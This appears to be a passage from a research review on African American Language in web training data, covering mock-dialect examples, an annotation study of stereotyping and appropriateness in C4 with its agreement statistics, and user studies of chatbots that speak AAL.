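Zebrowski (2009), in *Linguistic Markets and Symbolic Power in Television Commercials Using AAVE*, found that two American commercials fit Hill's idea of semantic derogation, although advertisers have a reason to avoid open mockery because they want to sell to as many people as possible. In a Subway commercial, a white woman at a drive-through orders a "badonkadonk butt" instead of blubber. In AAL the word compliments a woman's curves, but the commercial uses it for something fat and unappealing. In a Volkswagen commercial, a German engineer offers to "un-pimp" a Black man's gaudy car and has a crane fling it through the air. "Pimped" had meant expensively and attractively decorated. Zebrowski argues that the joke relies on a stereotype of African Americans as buyers of flashy junk.

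Brands also borrow AAL because it sounds current. Zebrowski connects this with "covert prestige", the unspoken value that people attach to nonstandard speech, which the linguist Peter Trudgill described in his work on English dialects. An advertiser can therefore profit from the coolness of AAL while making its speakers look ridiculous. Smokoski, in *Voicing the Other*, similarly describes social media users who don't speak AAL but use it to seem tough or cool, and who reproduce negative stereotypes of its speakers as they do so.

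The company posts that Deas and colleagues found in C4 are gentler than the Subway commercial. In one, the advertiser flatters the reader with "ball out", slang for spending lavishly. To show that marketing can misrepresent AAL, Deas and colleagues cite Jennifer Roth-Gordon, Jessica Harris and Stephanie Zamora (2020), who call this style "corporate cool" and argue that it makes white people comfortable. The title of their article mentions @brandssayingbae, a Twitter account that collected companies' attempts at slang.

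AAL speakers may be penalized for using the same features. Hill points out in *Language, Race, and White Public Space* that people listen closely for disorder in the speech of African Americans and Latinos but overlook almost identical signs of it in white people's speech. *The Superficial and Deep* quotes the linguist Geneva Smitherman, who recalls that her elementary school teachers put her back half a year because of how she spoke.

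### A parody CD review in Dolmino-mix

Deas and colleagues found a short review of a Ludacris CD in Dolmino-mix. It had an AAL score of 0.91, and its "Title" and "Review" labels suggest that it came from a collection of customer reviews. Such collections usually include star ratings but don't indicate whether the customer was joking.

| In the review | Standard English | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
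| "he keep rhymin", "he spell" | he keeps rhyming, he spells | Follows AAL grammar, which allows speakers to leave off the "-s" |
| "i b chillin" | I'm usually relaxing | Follows AAL grammar if the writer means a habit |
| "luda iz da tytest" | Luda is the best | Follows AAL grammar, because dropping "is" is optional |
| "It real tyte" | It's really good | Breaks the usual AAL pattern, in which the verb stays after "it" |
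| "da", "dis", "wit", "mouf", "eva" | the, this, with, mouth, ever | Real AAL pronunciations, some of which other varieties share |
| "iz", "hiz", "skillz", "tyte", "whyte", "hystory" | is, his, skills, tight, white, history | Eye dialect |
| "plaze" | place | Suggests a "z" sound that AAL speakers don't use in this word |

The grammar is better than one might expect. Only "It real tyte" is clearly ungrammatical, and a program that checked the other constructions would not flag them. The writer either knew some AAL or had read a lot of rap-influenced writing.

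The spelling is more revealing. Deas and colleagues quote about 60 words of the review, and roughly a dozen have spellings that reflect no difference in pronunciation or, like "plaze", suggest one that doesn't exist. "Skillz" alone would prove nothing, because rappers and their fans also spell it that way, but "plaze" suggests that the writer was changing letters to look funny without thinking about how anyone talks.

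The review mentions only one Black person, Ludacris, and makes no general statement about Black people. It praises him for rhyming about "hiz hoez" and for how he spells "mouf". Ludacris does boast about women in his songs, which the first remark exaggerates. The second apparently refers to his 2001 album *Word of Mouf*, whose title reflects an AAL pronunciation. He chose that spelling deliberately, but the reviewer treats it as a misspelling and praises him for it. To get the joke, a reader must already have an image of rappers as semiliterate and preoccupied with women.

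The reviewer is also a target. He mentions his white friends and closely resembles the white hip hop fan whose imitation is laughable, a stock character in the films that Bucholtz and Lopez studied. The line about spelling reads like a punch line, so the review is probably a parody, though a sincere teenager could have written it.

### Texts that look like mockery but may not be

FineWeb-Edu contains a passage with even denser respelling, in which someone explains how to make a tonic by boiling roots "wid a quawt uh watuh" and adding "cawn wisky". The classifier scored it 0.51. Deas and colleagues don't identify the source, but the spellings closely resemble those of *Drums and Shadows* (1940), a book of interviews with Black residents of coastal Georgia. The Georgia Writers' Project, a Depression-era government program, produced the book. The passage probably comes from it or a similar collection.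 If so, the speaker was a real person whose speech may have been closer to Gullah, the creole language of that coast, than to AAL.

Many of the spellings record real sounds, such as "dey" for "they" and "watuh" for "water". Others, including "haf" for "half" and "wisky" for "whiskey", are eye dialect. The transcriber used these spellings only for the speaker. The narrator's words in the same sentence, "pointing to a wild shrub", are in standard spelling, although the narrator presumably had an accent too. The spellings thus make an expert on medicinal plants look unschooled, even though the content is respectful of the speaker's knowledge.

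It also complicates the grammar test. The speaker leaves out the verb after "dat" when calling the mixture "a fambly tonic", much as the CD reviewer does after "it". Gullah may explain the omission, or the transcriber may have missed a faint "s". In either case, anyone who took the missing verb as proof that a text is fake would reject a real speaker as well as the parodist.

Members of the community can also exaggerate the dialect. Deas and colleagues cite Claudia Mitchell-Kernan's study of signifying and of "marking", which means imitating someone's voice and manner to comment on that person. A Black speaker who marks a pompous relative may exaggerate AAL features as much as any parodist, but the joke is about the relative, and the listeners know many other people who talk that way. *The Superficial and Deep*, written by a student who is a young Black woman from Cleveland, has playful section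 headings such as "Who Dey Is?" and "Dey See Me How?"

White hip hop fans who use AAL are harder to classify. Bucholtz and Lopez distinguish people who put on AAL for a moment from those who use it as part of their everyday style. They left *8 Mile* (2002) out of their collection because its star, the white rapper Eminem, talks in a similar way offscreen. But people who use AAL sincerely can still believe stereotypes. Zebrowski describes Cecelia Cutler's research on an upper-middle-class white boy who had adopted many features of AAL. He identified with hip hop partly through stereotyped ideas about gangs and street life. He didn't mean to insult anyone, but what he wrote might still link AAL with gangs.

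### Signs of an outsider's imitation

The best evidence of imitation is a grammatical form that speakers of African American Language wouldn't use, such as "gots felt". Misuse of "be" is nearly as good evidence, but harder to establish. In *Bulworth* (1998), a white politician raps "when you be a senator". Holding office is a lasting state, not a repeated event, so "be" is probably a mistake here. But "you" means senators in general, so a generous listener could interpret the line as describing something habitual.

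Correct use of rarer constructions is evidence against mock dialect, because someone who uses them correctly probably knows AAL well. Rickford, in *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, gives the example "He be steady runnin", meaning that he usually runs in a sustained, intense way. Language Jones' *Testifying While Black* includes "Don't nobody never say nothing to them" among its test sentences. It also describes stressed "been", which places a completed action in what feels like the distant past. The absence of these forms means little, because most short texts by native speakers lack them too. Scripts can also limit which forms appear. Bucholtz and Lopez cite research by Lea Harper (2006), who found that Hollywood gives even Black actors a much reduced version of AAL.

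Vocabulary is a weaker guide to whether a text is mock dialect. Stale slang, or a string of words about sex and guns, suggests an outsider's idea of the dialect. But slang dates quickly, so a page that a speaker of the dialect wrote in 2001 can also seem stale. A program can easily measure how often eye dialect appears, but a high count could come from a parodist, a rap fan or a folklorist.

All of these signs depend on people writing roughly as they talk. Arachne's *Online Imagined Black English* argues that frameworks for face-to-face speech may not suit online writing, which can follow its own norms. A native speaker may type in a way that nobody talks. The signs are therefore most useful when combined, and for sorting large collections where some errors are tolerable.

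### Intent, audience and the scraped page

Hill argued that racism depends on effects and not on conscious intent, and that people who mean no harm can still spread a stereotype. She was answering the objection, which many people raise, that a joke is mockery only if someone means it that way. White listeners often told her that they used Mock Spanish and were not racist, or that a Mexican American friend had sent them one of the cards.

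Her own evidence shows, however, that reactions vary with the audience. She often showed academics a *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which white television journalists pronounce Spanish names with exaggerated accents in front of a Latino colleague. Her mostly white audiences always laughed, and she suspected that the sketch relieved their discomfort about Spanish. Spanish-speaking Americans told her that they saw their own irritation in the Latino character. They resented that white people were admired for speaking a little Spanish while their own fluency counted against them. Among Mexican Americans, some college freshmen and sophomores found her examples of Mock Spanish funny, while older people almost always disliked them.

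The same words can be an insult in one setting and a shared joke in another. The difference shrinks when the audience is large and doesn't know the scriptwriter. *The importance of being earnest*, an article on Mock Spanish in the mass media, argues that good intentions and a friendly relationship soften these jokes less in the media than in private conversation.

A scraped page doesn't record the writer's intention, and clues to the audience may have disappeared with the page's layout. A developer who wants to keep friendly jokes and discard hostile ones therefore usually has only the wording to judge by. This doesn't prove that form alone makes something mockery.

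Some pages retain a clue, such as the parody's title, "The Ebology O Blato", but even a careful reader can miss it. *The Superficial and Deep* presents the Socrates parody as a genuine sample of Ebonics and praises the dialect for adding "flavor" to a serious subject, even though the student who wrote the essay had grown up hearing AAL every day and her source was an article with "linguistic racism" in its title. Her essay opens with lines by the Black poet Sterling Brown, who spelled "the" as "de", as the parodist did, but did not intend to mock anyone. A crawler that collected her page would pick up the poem, the parody and her playful headings together, along with her sincere explanation that the parody shows how Ebonics speakers talk.

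## How native speakers rated the texts for stereotyping and appropriateness

Deas and colleagues also asked their three annotators, all native speakers of African American Language (AAL), whether the texts from C4 reinforced stereotypes and whether a language model should write such texts. On average, the annotators judged that about a quarter of the texts with AAL features reinforced stereotypes and that about a quarter were inappropriate for a model to write. However, they barely agreed on which texts these were.

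### The two questions

Deas and colleagues paid three annotators $22.50 an hour and assigned each 420 texts, including 50 that were assigned to all three. Two annotators finished and the third completed 299. Together they rated 1,054 texts, so most texts had only one rater.

Annotators rated stereotyping and appropriateness only for texts in which they saw AAL features. The published shares for each score band imply that they rated about 360 of the 1,054 texts. These probably include advertisements and automatically assembled pages, because annotators apparently didn't have to decide that a human wrote a text before rating it.

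The annotators rated the texts for stereotyping and appropriateness on a scale from 0 to 3, where higher numbers meant more stereotypical or more appropriate. For stereotyping, they judged whether the text does or could reflect "any stereotypical or harmful representations of AAL or its speakers", and were encouraged to consider whether the AAL seemed exaggerated or mocking. For appropriateness, they judged whether it could ever be right for a language model to answer a user with the text.

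The two percentages don't measure objections by the same standard, because the wording makes it easier to object on the stereotyping question than on the appropriateness question. The word "could" lets annotators flag a text that might reinforce a stereotype even if the writer meant no harm. Because the appropriateness question uses the word "ever", annotators should call a text appropriate if they can imagine one reasonable request for it.

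Deas and colleagues did not define either term in detail because they wanted the annotators' own perspectives, an approach that follows sociolinguistic research on attitudes to language. One annotator could therefore flag a sincere rap lyric about guns as stereotypical, while another could reserve the label for mockery, and both would be following the instructions.

### Results with and without the block list

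| Judgment of texts with AAL features | C4.en | C4.en.noBlocklist |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforces stereotypes | 24.5% | 40.7% |
| Inappropriate for a model to generate | 28.9% | 48.1% |

The two figures for C4.en appear in the paper's text. The others come from the labels on a bar chart. Based on the order of the labels, 40.7% is the figure for stereotyping and 48.1% is the figure for appropriateness.

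Deas and colleagues write in their abstract that "more than 25%" of AAL texts in C4 may be perceived as inappropriate and as reinforcing harmful stereotypes. In the filtered corpus, native speakers rated 28.9% of the texts as inappropriate and 24.5% as stereotypical, so the abstract's figure holds only for inappropriateness and can't be the share of texts with both problems. The paper doesn't give the overlap, so the share with at least one problem could be anywhere from 28.9% to about 53%.

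It is also unclear which texts the right-hand column describes. If it covers the whole of C4.en.noBlocklist, including the texts that are also in C4.en, the pages that the block list removes must be much worse than the rest, with roughly 68% stereotypical and 80% inappropriate. But elsewhere Deas and colleagues use "unfiltered" for the removed pages alone. If they do so here, the rates for the whole corpus would be about 31% and 36%. (Both calculations assume that AAL texts divide between kept and removed pages in the same proportion as the documents the classifier labeled AAL.)

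### Weighting by AAL score

Deas and colleagues chose mostly texts with high AAL scores because many earlier studies had used a cut-off of 0.8. Such texts are rare in C4, so a simple average of the ratings would not have represented the corpus. The researchers therefore weighted the share of flagged texts in each score band by the number of C4 documents in that band.

| AAL score | Planned share of annotated texts | Share of C4 documents scoring at least 0.5 |
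|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 10% | 70% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 15% | 21% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 30% | 7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 35% | 1.5% |
| above 0.9 | 10% | 0.2% |

Suppose the annotators had flagged 20% of the texts in the lowest band and 40% in every other band. The simple average would be 38%, because nine-tenths of the sample comes from the higher bands. The weighted average would be 0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 40% = 26%.

The correction is necessary, but it makes the result depend on very few texts. The lowest band supplied about 105 of the annotated texts. If three-quarters of those came from C4.en, as in the sample overall, and 45% had AAL features, about 35 texts determine 70% of each C4.en figure. Changing one text's rating would move the figure by two percentage points. Sampling error alone is roughly ±10 points, so the difference between 24.5% and "more than 25%" has no practical importance.

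The figures for the version without the block list are even less reliable, because only a quarter of the sample came from it. That leaves about a dozen texts with AAL features in the lowest band, and each could move the result by about six points.

### Three rated examples

Deas and colleagues print three texts from C4.en with their ratings.

| Text | Appropriateness (0–3) | Stereotyping (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
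| A news item about the rapper Drake's song attacking Meek Mill | 3 | 1 |
| A comment, apparently by a rap fan, about "MOB muzic", with a swear word partly replaced by asterisks | 0 | 2 |
| A one-line remark that begins "He gon" and contains a respelled swear word | 0 | 0 |

The news item is almost entirely in mainstream English. Its clearest AAL feature is the missing "-s" in "he freestyle about his former friend", which could equally be a typo. It still counts as a text with AAL features under the annotators' generous standard.

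The remark beginning "He gon" received the lowest possible rating for appropriateness but drew no objection for stereotyping. The writer drops "is" before "gon", where AAL speakers drop it most often, and says something about one person without implying anything about a group. The fan's comment also contains swearing, but it received a 2 for stereotyping. The annotator may have associated "mob" with gangs, although here the word seems to refer to music.

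None of the three texts is both stereotypical and appropriate, but a brand's polite, clumsy imitation of AAL could be. A filter that removed swearing would keep such a post and delete the "He gon" remark, so the rate of inappropriate text is a poor measure of the rate of stereotyping.

### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators can agree on many texts by luck, especially if both flag only a few. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

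κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the annotators would agree if each flagged as many texts as they actually did but chose them at random. If both flag 25% of texts, the probability that they both flag a given text is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and the probability that they both leave it unflagged is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Their chance agreement is the sum, 62.5%. The table applies the formula to two annotators who each flag 20 of the same 80 texts.

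| Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 60 | 100% | 1 |
| 14 | 12 | 54 | 85% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 30 | 45 | 62.5% | 0 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 50% | −0.33 |

A kappa of 0 means knowing one annotator's answer doesn't help predict the other's. A negative kappa means the annotators agreed less often than they would by chance.

Kappa can also be low when annotators agree on most texts. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) note that it can be close to 0 even when observed agreement is 85%, if nearly all the cases fall in the same category. If two annotators each flag one text in 14 and pick different ones, they agree on 12 of the 14, but kappa is about −0.08.

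### Agreement between the annotators

Deas and colleagues report the average kappa across all pairs of the three annotators. They calculated it for the four-point scale and again after converting ratings of 0 and 1 to "no" and 2 and 3 to "yes". They also report a rank correlation, which measures whether annotators put the texts in a similar order even if one is stricter than another.

| Question | Kappa, yes or no | Kappa, four points | Rank correlation | Support |
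|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has AAL features | 0.747 | 0.357 | 0.699 | 121 |
| By a native speaker | 0.619 | 0.095 | 0.572 | 121 |
| Human-written | 0.581 | 0.226 | 0.588 | 121 |
| Appropriate to generate | 0.188 | 0.101 | 0.336 | 41 |
| Stereotypical | −0.021 | 0.009 | 0.083 | 41 |

Agreement on stereotyping was no better than chance on any of the three measures, and agreement on appropriateness was slight. The rank correlation of 0.336 suggests that the annotators had some shared sense of which texts were worse but used different thresholds.

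"Support" is the amount of data behind each figure, almost certainly measured as the number of comparisons between two annotators' ratings of the same text. It cannot be the number of texts, because 121 is more than the 50 texts that all three annotators received. The figures for stereotyping and appropriateness are therefore based on about 14 texts for each pair of annotators, and probably on fewer than 20 different texts in all.

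With so little data, both kappa values are very uncertain. If the 41 comparisons are treated as independent, the margin of error is about ±0.3, so the true kappa could lie between about −0.3 and 0.3 for stereotyping, and between −0.1 and 0.5 for appropriateness. These ranges overlap, so the data don't establish that the annotators agreed more about appropriateness. But agreement about stereotyping was probably well below the 0.75 for AAL features.

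Even that comparison favors the question about AAL features, because the 121 comparisons include product pages and lists of names with no AAL, which are easy to agree about. The 41 include only texts in which the annotators had seen AAL features, which are harder to judge.

### Different attitudes or an unreliable measurement?

Deas and colleagues expected low agreement because what counts as stereotypical or appropriate depends on personal attitudes. They conclude that developers need to hear from a variety of AAL speakers. Their explanation is reasonable, since two speakers can both recognize a line as a rap lyric and still disagree about whether it harms anyone. The same annotators agreed well about AAL features, so general carelessness is an unlikely cause of the low agreement.

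The other possibility is that the question didn't measure anything stable. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) says researchers increasingly treat disagreement as information. It also cites a taxonomy that separates real differences of opinion from disagreement caused by carelessness, ambiguity or missing information. The stereotyping question was ambiguous because it covered harm to the language as well as to its speakers, and information was missing because an annotator who saw only a text had to guess whether it came from a fan forum or a humor site.

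How much annotators agree can depend heavily on their instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.20. Another group received a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15. The third group used detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. A short definition would therefore probably not have helped Deas and colleagues much, but full guidelines might have raised agreement considerably.

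Detailed guidelines raise agreement by making annotators apply one rule consistently, which is useful for building a filter but hides the annotators' own opinions. Röttger and colleagues recommend choosing either to enforce one rule or to collect opinions. They also warn that when researchers invite opinions, low agreement could come from real differences in belief or from mistakes, and kappa cannot distinguish them. The kappa of 0.20 in their opinion group is compatible with both of the low values in the AAL study, given how few comparisons that study had.

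Asking the annotators to rate the same texts again a few weeks later would help to explain why they disagreed. Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish agreement between observers from an observer's agreement with their own earlier ratings. If annotators repeated their own answers but still differed from each other, their attitudes would be stable but different. If they contradicted their own earlier answers, the measurement would be at fault. Deas and colleagues do not report a second round of ratings.

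Separate results for each annotator would help too. In a teaching example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal. One calls 60% abnormal, while the others call 30–45% abnormal. Leaving that doctor out raises the average kappa from 0.45 to 0.75. A single strict annotator could similarly have lowered the agreement in the AAL study and made many of the objections.

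### What remains of the 24.5% and 28.9%

If the annotators' attitudes really differed, 24.5% is the average rate at which people like them judge texts to be stereotypical, not the share of the corpus that is stereotypical. Suppose each of the three would flag 24.5% of the texts and their choices were unrelated, as a kappa near zero implies. At least one of them would then flag 57% of the texts, so a developer who removed every flagged text would lose more than half of the AAL. All three would flag only 1.5%, so removing texts only when the annotators agreed unanimously would leave the corpus almost unchanged.

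The 28.9% rejection rate is slightly more reliable than the stereotyping ratings. With a kappa of 0.188, an annotator would reject about 42% of the texts that a colleague had rejected, compared with 29% of texts in general. For stereotyping, an annotator would be no more likely to object to a text if a colleague had objected to it.

These rates still wouldn't describe AAL speakers as a whole. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of beliefs about each text takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. They cite Sap and colleagues (2021), who collected toxicity ratings from 641 people but for only 15 texts. Deas and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not be representative. They chose people with training in linguistics or language technology, who may be quicker than other speakers to notice a caricature, or more tolerant of unusual spelling.

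If the disagreement came mostly from an unreliable question, the 24.5% is much weaker evidence about C4. It would largely reflect how readily the annotators chose the upper half of the scale when unsure. The true share of stereotypical texts, by any consistent definition, could be much lower or higher.

There is weak evidence that the ratings were not purely random. Random answers should produce similar rates with and without the block list, but the rates without it were 16 points higher for stereotyping and 19 points higher for appropriateness. The annotators may have been reacting to the blocked words, but gaps of that size could also arise by chance when the rates depend mostly on a dozen texts. Real differences in attitude and an ambiguous question probably both contributed to the disagreement, but the published data do not show how much each did.

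### How many documents in C4

Deas and colleagues don't convert their percentages into numbers of documents. A rough conversion is possible, but it depends heavily on how much of the text that the classifier labeled AAL really has AAL features.

| Assumption about C4.en | Documents with AAL features | Judged stereotypical | Judged inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only documents scoring at least 0.5, of which 42% have AAL features | 25,300 | 6,200 | 7,300 |
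| Apply the same 42% to every document labeled AAL | 118,000 | 28,900 | 34,100 |
| Treat every document labeled AAL as correct | 280,604 | 68,700 | 81,100 |

The 42% is the classifier's accuracy as estimated from the annotators' judgments. The top row is the most cautious because it stays within the range of scores that the annotators saw. It amounts to about one stereotypical document in every 59,000 in C4.en. The middle row depends on the untested assumption that lower-scoring documents are just as likely to contain AAL and to draw an objection. The bottom row is implausible because the annotators found no AAL features in more than half of the texts they read.

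C4 may contain more text that demeans AAL speakers than even the bottom row shows, because that row leaves out any mockery the classifier missed, such as a page that ridicules AAL in mainstream English.

Sampling error in the ratings also affects all the estimates. In the top row, an error of ten percentage points in either direction would put the number of stereotypical documents between about 3,700 and 8,700. In the lowest score band, the annotators read about 35 texts with AAL features, each representing more than 500 documents in the corpus.

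## Grounds for calling dialect text inappropriate for a model to generate

Annotators rated 28.9% of the African American Language (AAL) texts in C4.en inappropriate for a model to write, possibly for very different reasons. A text might contain swearing, describe violence, mock AAL speakers or get their grammar wrong, or the annotator might not want a company's software to use AAL at all. Deas and colleagues gave annotators space for comments but no list of reasons to choose from. They do note that many of the texts rated inappropriate contain blocked words, respelled or partly hidden by asterisks, so swearing was probably a common reason.

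Each objection needs a different remedy. The first example in the table is one of the rated texts from C4.en, and the others are invented.

| Ground | A text that fails on this ground alone | A change that would remove the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity or slurs | The remark that begins "He gon" and contains a respelled swear word | Replace the swear word |
| Violent or sexual content | "We finna jump him after school" | Change what happens |
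| Mockery | A comic courtroom scene in which only the fool speaks AAL, all of it grammatical | Let the judge and the lawyers speak AAL too |
| False or exaggerated grammar | "I be looking at your account right now" | Change "I be" to "I'm" |
| No standing to speak AAL | "Your package ain't come yet", from a delivery company's chatbot | Have an AAL speaker say it |

### Words and subjects

A chatbot answers strangers and often can't tell whether it is talking to a child, which is a good reason for it not to swear unprompted in any dialect. The case against slurs is stronger. Many Black Americans use the n-word with each other in a friendly or neutral sense, and one lyric in C4.en uses it to mean little more than "man". But whether the word is friendly depends largely on who says it to whom, and a model that copied the lyric perfectly would still lack the relationship that makes the word acceptable.

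However, the question was whether it could *ever* be right for a model to write the text. A user might want an uncensored transcript of an interview, or an explanation of an insult someone sent them. If the question is taken literally, a text should rarely get a 0 for swearing alone.

"We finna jump him after school" is a threat in grammatical AAL ("finna" means "about to"). It would be just as bad in White Mainstream English (WME), so the dialect isn't the problem. Such content may still warrant closer attention in AAL, because if a model uses AAL mainly when the subject is guns or sex, users may come to associate the dialect with those subjects, even if they asked for every reply. This objection applies to the model's output as a whole, so an annotator who reads one text at a time cannot assess it. Writing AAL about other subjects would do more to fix the problem than deleting individual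 texts.

### Mockery and bad grammar

Texts that mock AAL often get its grammar wrong too, as the parodies of Ebonics did, but a text can do either without the other. In the courtroom scene, the fool's lines could all be accurate AAL. The ridicule comes from giving the dialect only to him, which a grammar check would miss. A popular chatbot could cast AAL speakers this way in thousands of stories without any single user noticing a pattern.

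"I be looking at your account right now" is polite and helpful, but it misuses habitual "be". People who don't know AAL may take the sentence as a sample of it and conclude that its speakers put "be" anywhere. AAL speakers may well hear the sentence as mockery, even if the developers didn't intend any. Text in which every sentence is correct has a similar effect if it uses AAL features far more often than speakers do in conversation.

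### Whether a machine can speak AAL at all

Some people would object to "Your package ain't come yet" from a chatbot even though an AAL speaker might say it. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Like Us, Hunty* that people connect the right to use a group's language with the ability to identify as a member. A model can't meet that condition because it is not a person, so more accurate AAL grammar wouldn't answer the objection. It might worsen the problem by making a false claim to an identity more convincing.

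The objection also applies to companies, which can use AAL to seem friendly without giving its speakers any say in the result or any share of the profit. One participant in the study disliked the idea of AI using AAL, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black".

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, describe Liv, an AI-run profile that Meta introduced in September 2023 and presented as a "proud Black queer momma of two". Liv's posts described celebrating Juneteenth and Kwanzaa and praised her mom's collard greens and fried chicken. The profile went viral in 2025, critics called it a caricature, and Meta shut it down. A real woman could have posted all of this without offending many people, but Liv had no mother or children, so the details did little except signal that she was Black.

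A rule against models generating AAL would have drawbacks too. WME also belongs to a particular group, although many users hear it as neutral, and a chatbot that uses only WME reinforces its position as the language of technology. The rule would be hard to apply to autocomplete, because the finished message is the user's own. It is also unclear whether the rule should cover Latimer, a commercial model nicknamed "The Black ChatGPT". *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of the few models that give prominence to the experiences of Black and brown people. If the objection is to the company and not the machine, it might not apply to a model that AAL speakers built and controlled.

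### A survey of 104 Black Americans

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans familiar with AAL which language variety they would want each of seven kinds of software to use. The participants were 25 to 64 years old, averaging 34, and 81 had attended at least some college. The table gives the number who chose each answer.

| Software | Always WME | Let the user choose | Detect and adapt | Always AAL | No preference |
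|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email autocomplete | 72 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Customer service chatbot | 43 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| Educational avatar | 40 | 36 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Professional assistant | 35 | 39 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Personal assistant | 30 | 35 | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| Household assistant | 27 | 32 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Text message autocomplete | 22 | 34 | 34 | 7 | 7 |

Participants leaned toward WME in formal settings and toward a choice in casual ones, but email was the only case where a majority gave the same answer. Even for a professional assistant, slightly more people wanted a choice than wanted WME every time. Three of the answers would allow the software to use AAL at least sometimes. More than half the participants chose one of these three in five of the seven cases, ranging from 56 for the educational avatar to 75 for text messages.

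In both autocomplete rows, the software finishes the user's own sentences, so any objection to a machine claiming a Black identity should apply equally to both. Yet 72 people wanted WME every time for email and only 22 did for text messages, so the setting must account for most of that gap. Some annotators of C4 may likewise have rejected a text because they pictured a chatbot writing it in an office. That would be a sixth ground, and it would reveal little about the text itself.

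Participants also preferred choosing a variety to having the software detect theirs, except for text messages, where the two answers tied. *Should AI Mimic People?* suggests a reason. It interviewed 13 Black Americans and observed them using Google Docs and ChatGPT. Interviewees were uncomfortable when the tools attempted AAL because the output seemed to rest on unwarranted assumptions about them, and they wondered where those assumptions came from. The sample was small, and 12 of the 13 were under 35, but the complaint makes sense. Software that adapts automatically has to infer who someone is from how they write, which isn't necessary if users can choose the variety in a setting.

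An important limitation of the survey is that respondents had to imagine the software they were asked about. They may have pictured fluent AAL. Some of those who wanted a choice might also never turn AAL on.

### Two experiments with chatbots that use AAL

When people see actual AAL from a chatbot, they tend to prefer WME. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues showed 498 Black Americans who used AAL two short videos designed to test attention. After each video, participants answered difficult questions about details, such as the color of a woman's watch, with help from a simulated chatbot that used WME for one video and AAL for the other. Its suggestions contained a friendly opening and an expression of moderate confidence but no answer, so participants could judge it only by its language. For each question, they chose whether to use the chatbot's response or work out the answer themselves.

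The main results cover the 399 participants who recognized the difference between the two chatbots. They relied slightly more on the one that used WME, by 0.12 standard deviations. They also trusted it more, found it more satisfying and were less frustrated with it, each by about 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. The difference was larger, at 0.44, when participants directly stated their preference.

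Basoah and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AAL chatbot as intruding on Black culture, but only a few comments support this. Of the 498 comments, 7 called the chatbot disrespectful and 17 called it unnatural (counts converted from the published percentages). In contrast, 78 described the WME chatbot as easy to understand, and 58 mentioned its formality. Another 44 said that the AAL chatbot resonated with them, and one of these read, "Her answers felt more like me talking". Clarity and habit therefore probably explain more of the preference for the WME chatbot than a belief that machines have no right to use AAL.

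A parallel experiment with 487 speakers of Queer slang also counts against standing as the main explanation. A model can be neither Black nor queer, yet these participants showed no overall preference between WME and their own slang. They felt more connected to the chatbot that used the slang, although it frustrated them more. The researchers point out that AAL speakers often learn the variety at home as children, while most people pick up Queer slang later. This may make an imitation of AAL feel more personal.

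The quality of the AAL is another possible cause. GPT-4 translated the suggestions, and groups of five people checked which variety each one matched best. The researchers kept ten phrases that at least four of the five had identified as AAL. A caricature could pass this check because it would still resemble AAL more than any other variety. Some participants may therefore have been reacting to unnatural phrases rather than to the idea of a chatbot using AAL, and the experiment can't distinguish between these reactions.

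*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) varied how much AAL a chatbot used. Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o translated the chatbot's turns in 100 ten-turn conversations into light, medium and heavy AAL. The conversations came from five areas, including healthcare, education and shopping. Twelve university students who had grown up around AAL and often used it rated the written conversations, and eight rated spoken versions.

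WME scored best on every measure in the written conversations, and its leads were especially large for trustworthiness and fit with the chatbot's role. But the students rated light and medium AAL about as inoffensive as WME. They could evidently find a reply unsuitable for a doctor or a teacher without finding it offensive, and a single rating of appropriateness would not have shown the difference.

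Heavy AAL scored worst, including on offensiveness, although it still scored on the inoffensive side of the scale. It averaged more than three phonetic respellings per turn, far more than the lighter versions. Finch and colleagues think the respellings made it seem exaggerated. That is likely, but the heavy versions' lower scores for grammar and for keeping the original meaning could also have contributed. The models were supposed to sound like a middle-aged African American woman, but evaluators commented that most of them sounded like a young man.

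The spoken results are harder to reconcile with a general objection to machines that sound Black. The researchers gave the chatbot an African American voice, based on a short clip from a recorded interview. The students rated WME in this voice above WME in a standard American voice on every measure. With a little AAL added, they still rated it above the standard voice for warmth, similarity to themselves and willingness to engage, but they again rated heavy AAL poorly. These students didn't regard a Black voice as inappropriate, though eight are too few to settle the matter.

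Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models might get a better reception if people objected mainly to poor AAL, but better AAL wouldn't help if they objected to a machine speaking it at all.

In a study published in 2026, Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 users of companion chatbots and had them try one whose race and gender the researchers could set. Some rejected overt signs of race but still expected culturally distinctive replies, and the interviewees disagreed about which portrayals were meaningful and which were stereotypes. The chatbot's instructions named a race, not a dialect, so the findings apply only indirectly to AAL. They do suggest that a developer can't satisfy everyone just by adding or removing cultural markers.

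### How raters' identity and beliefs affect what they find offensive

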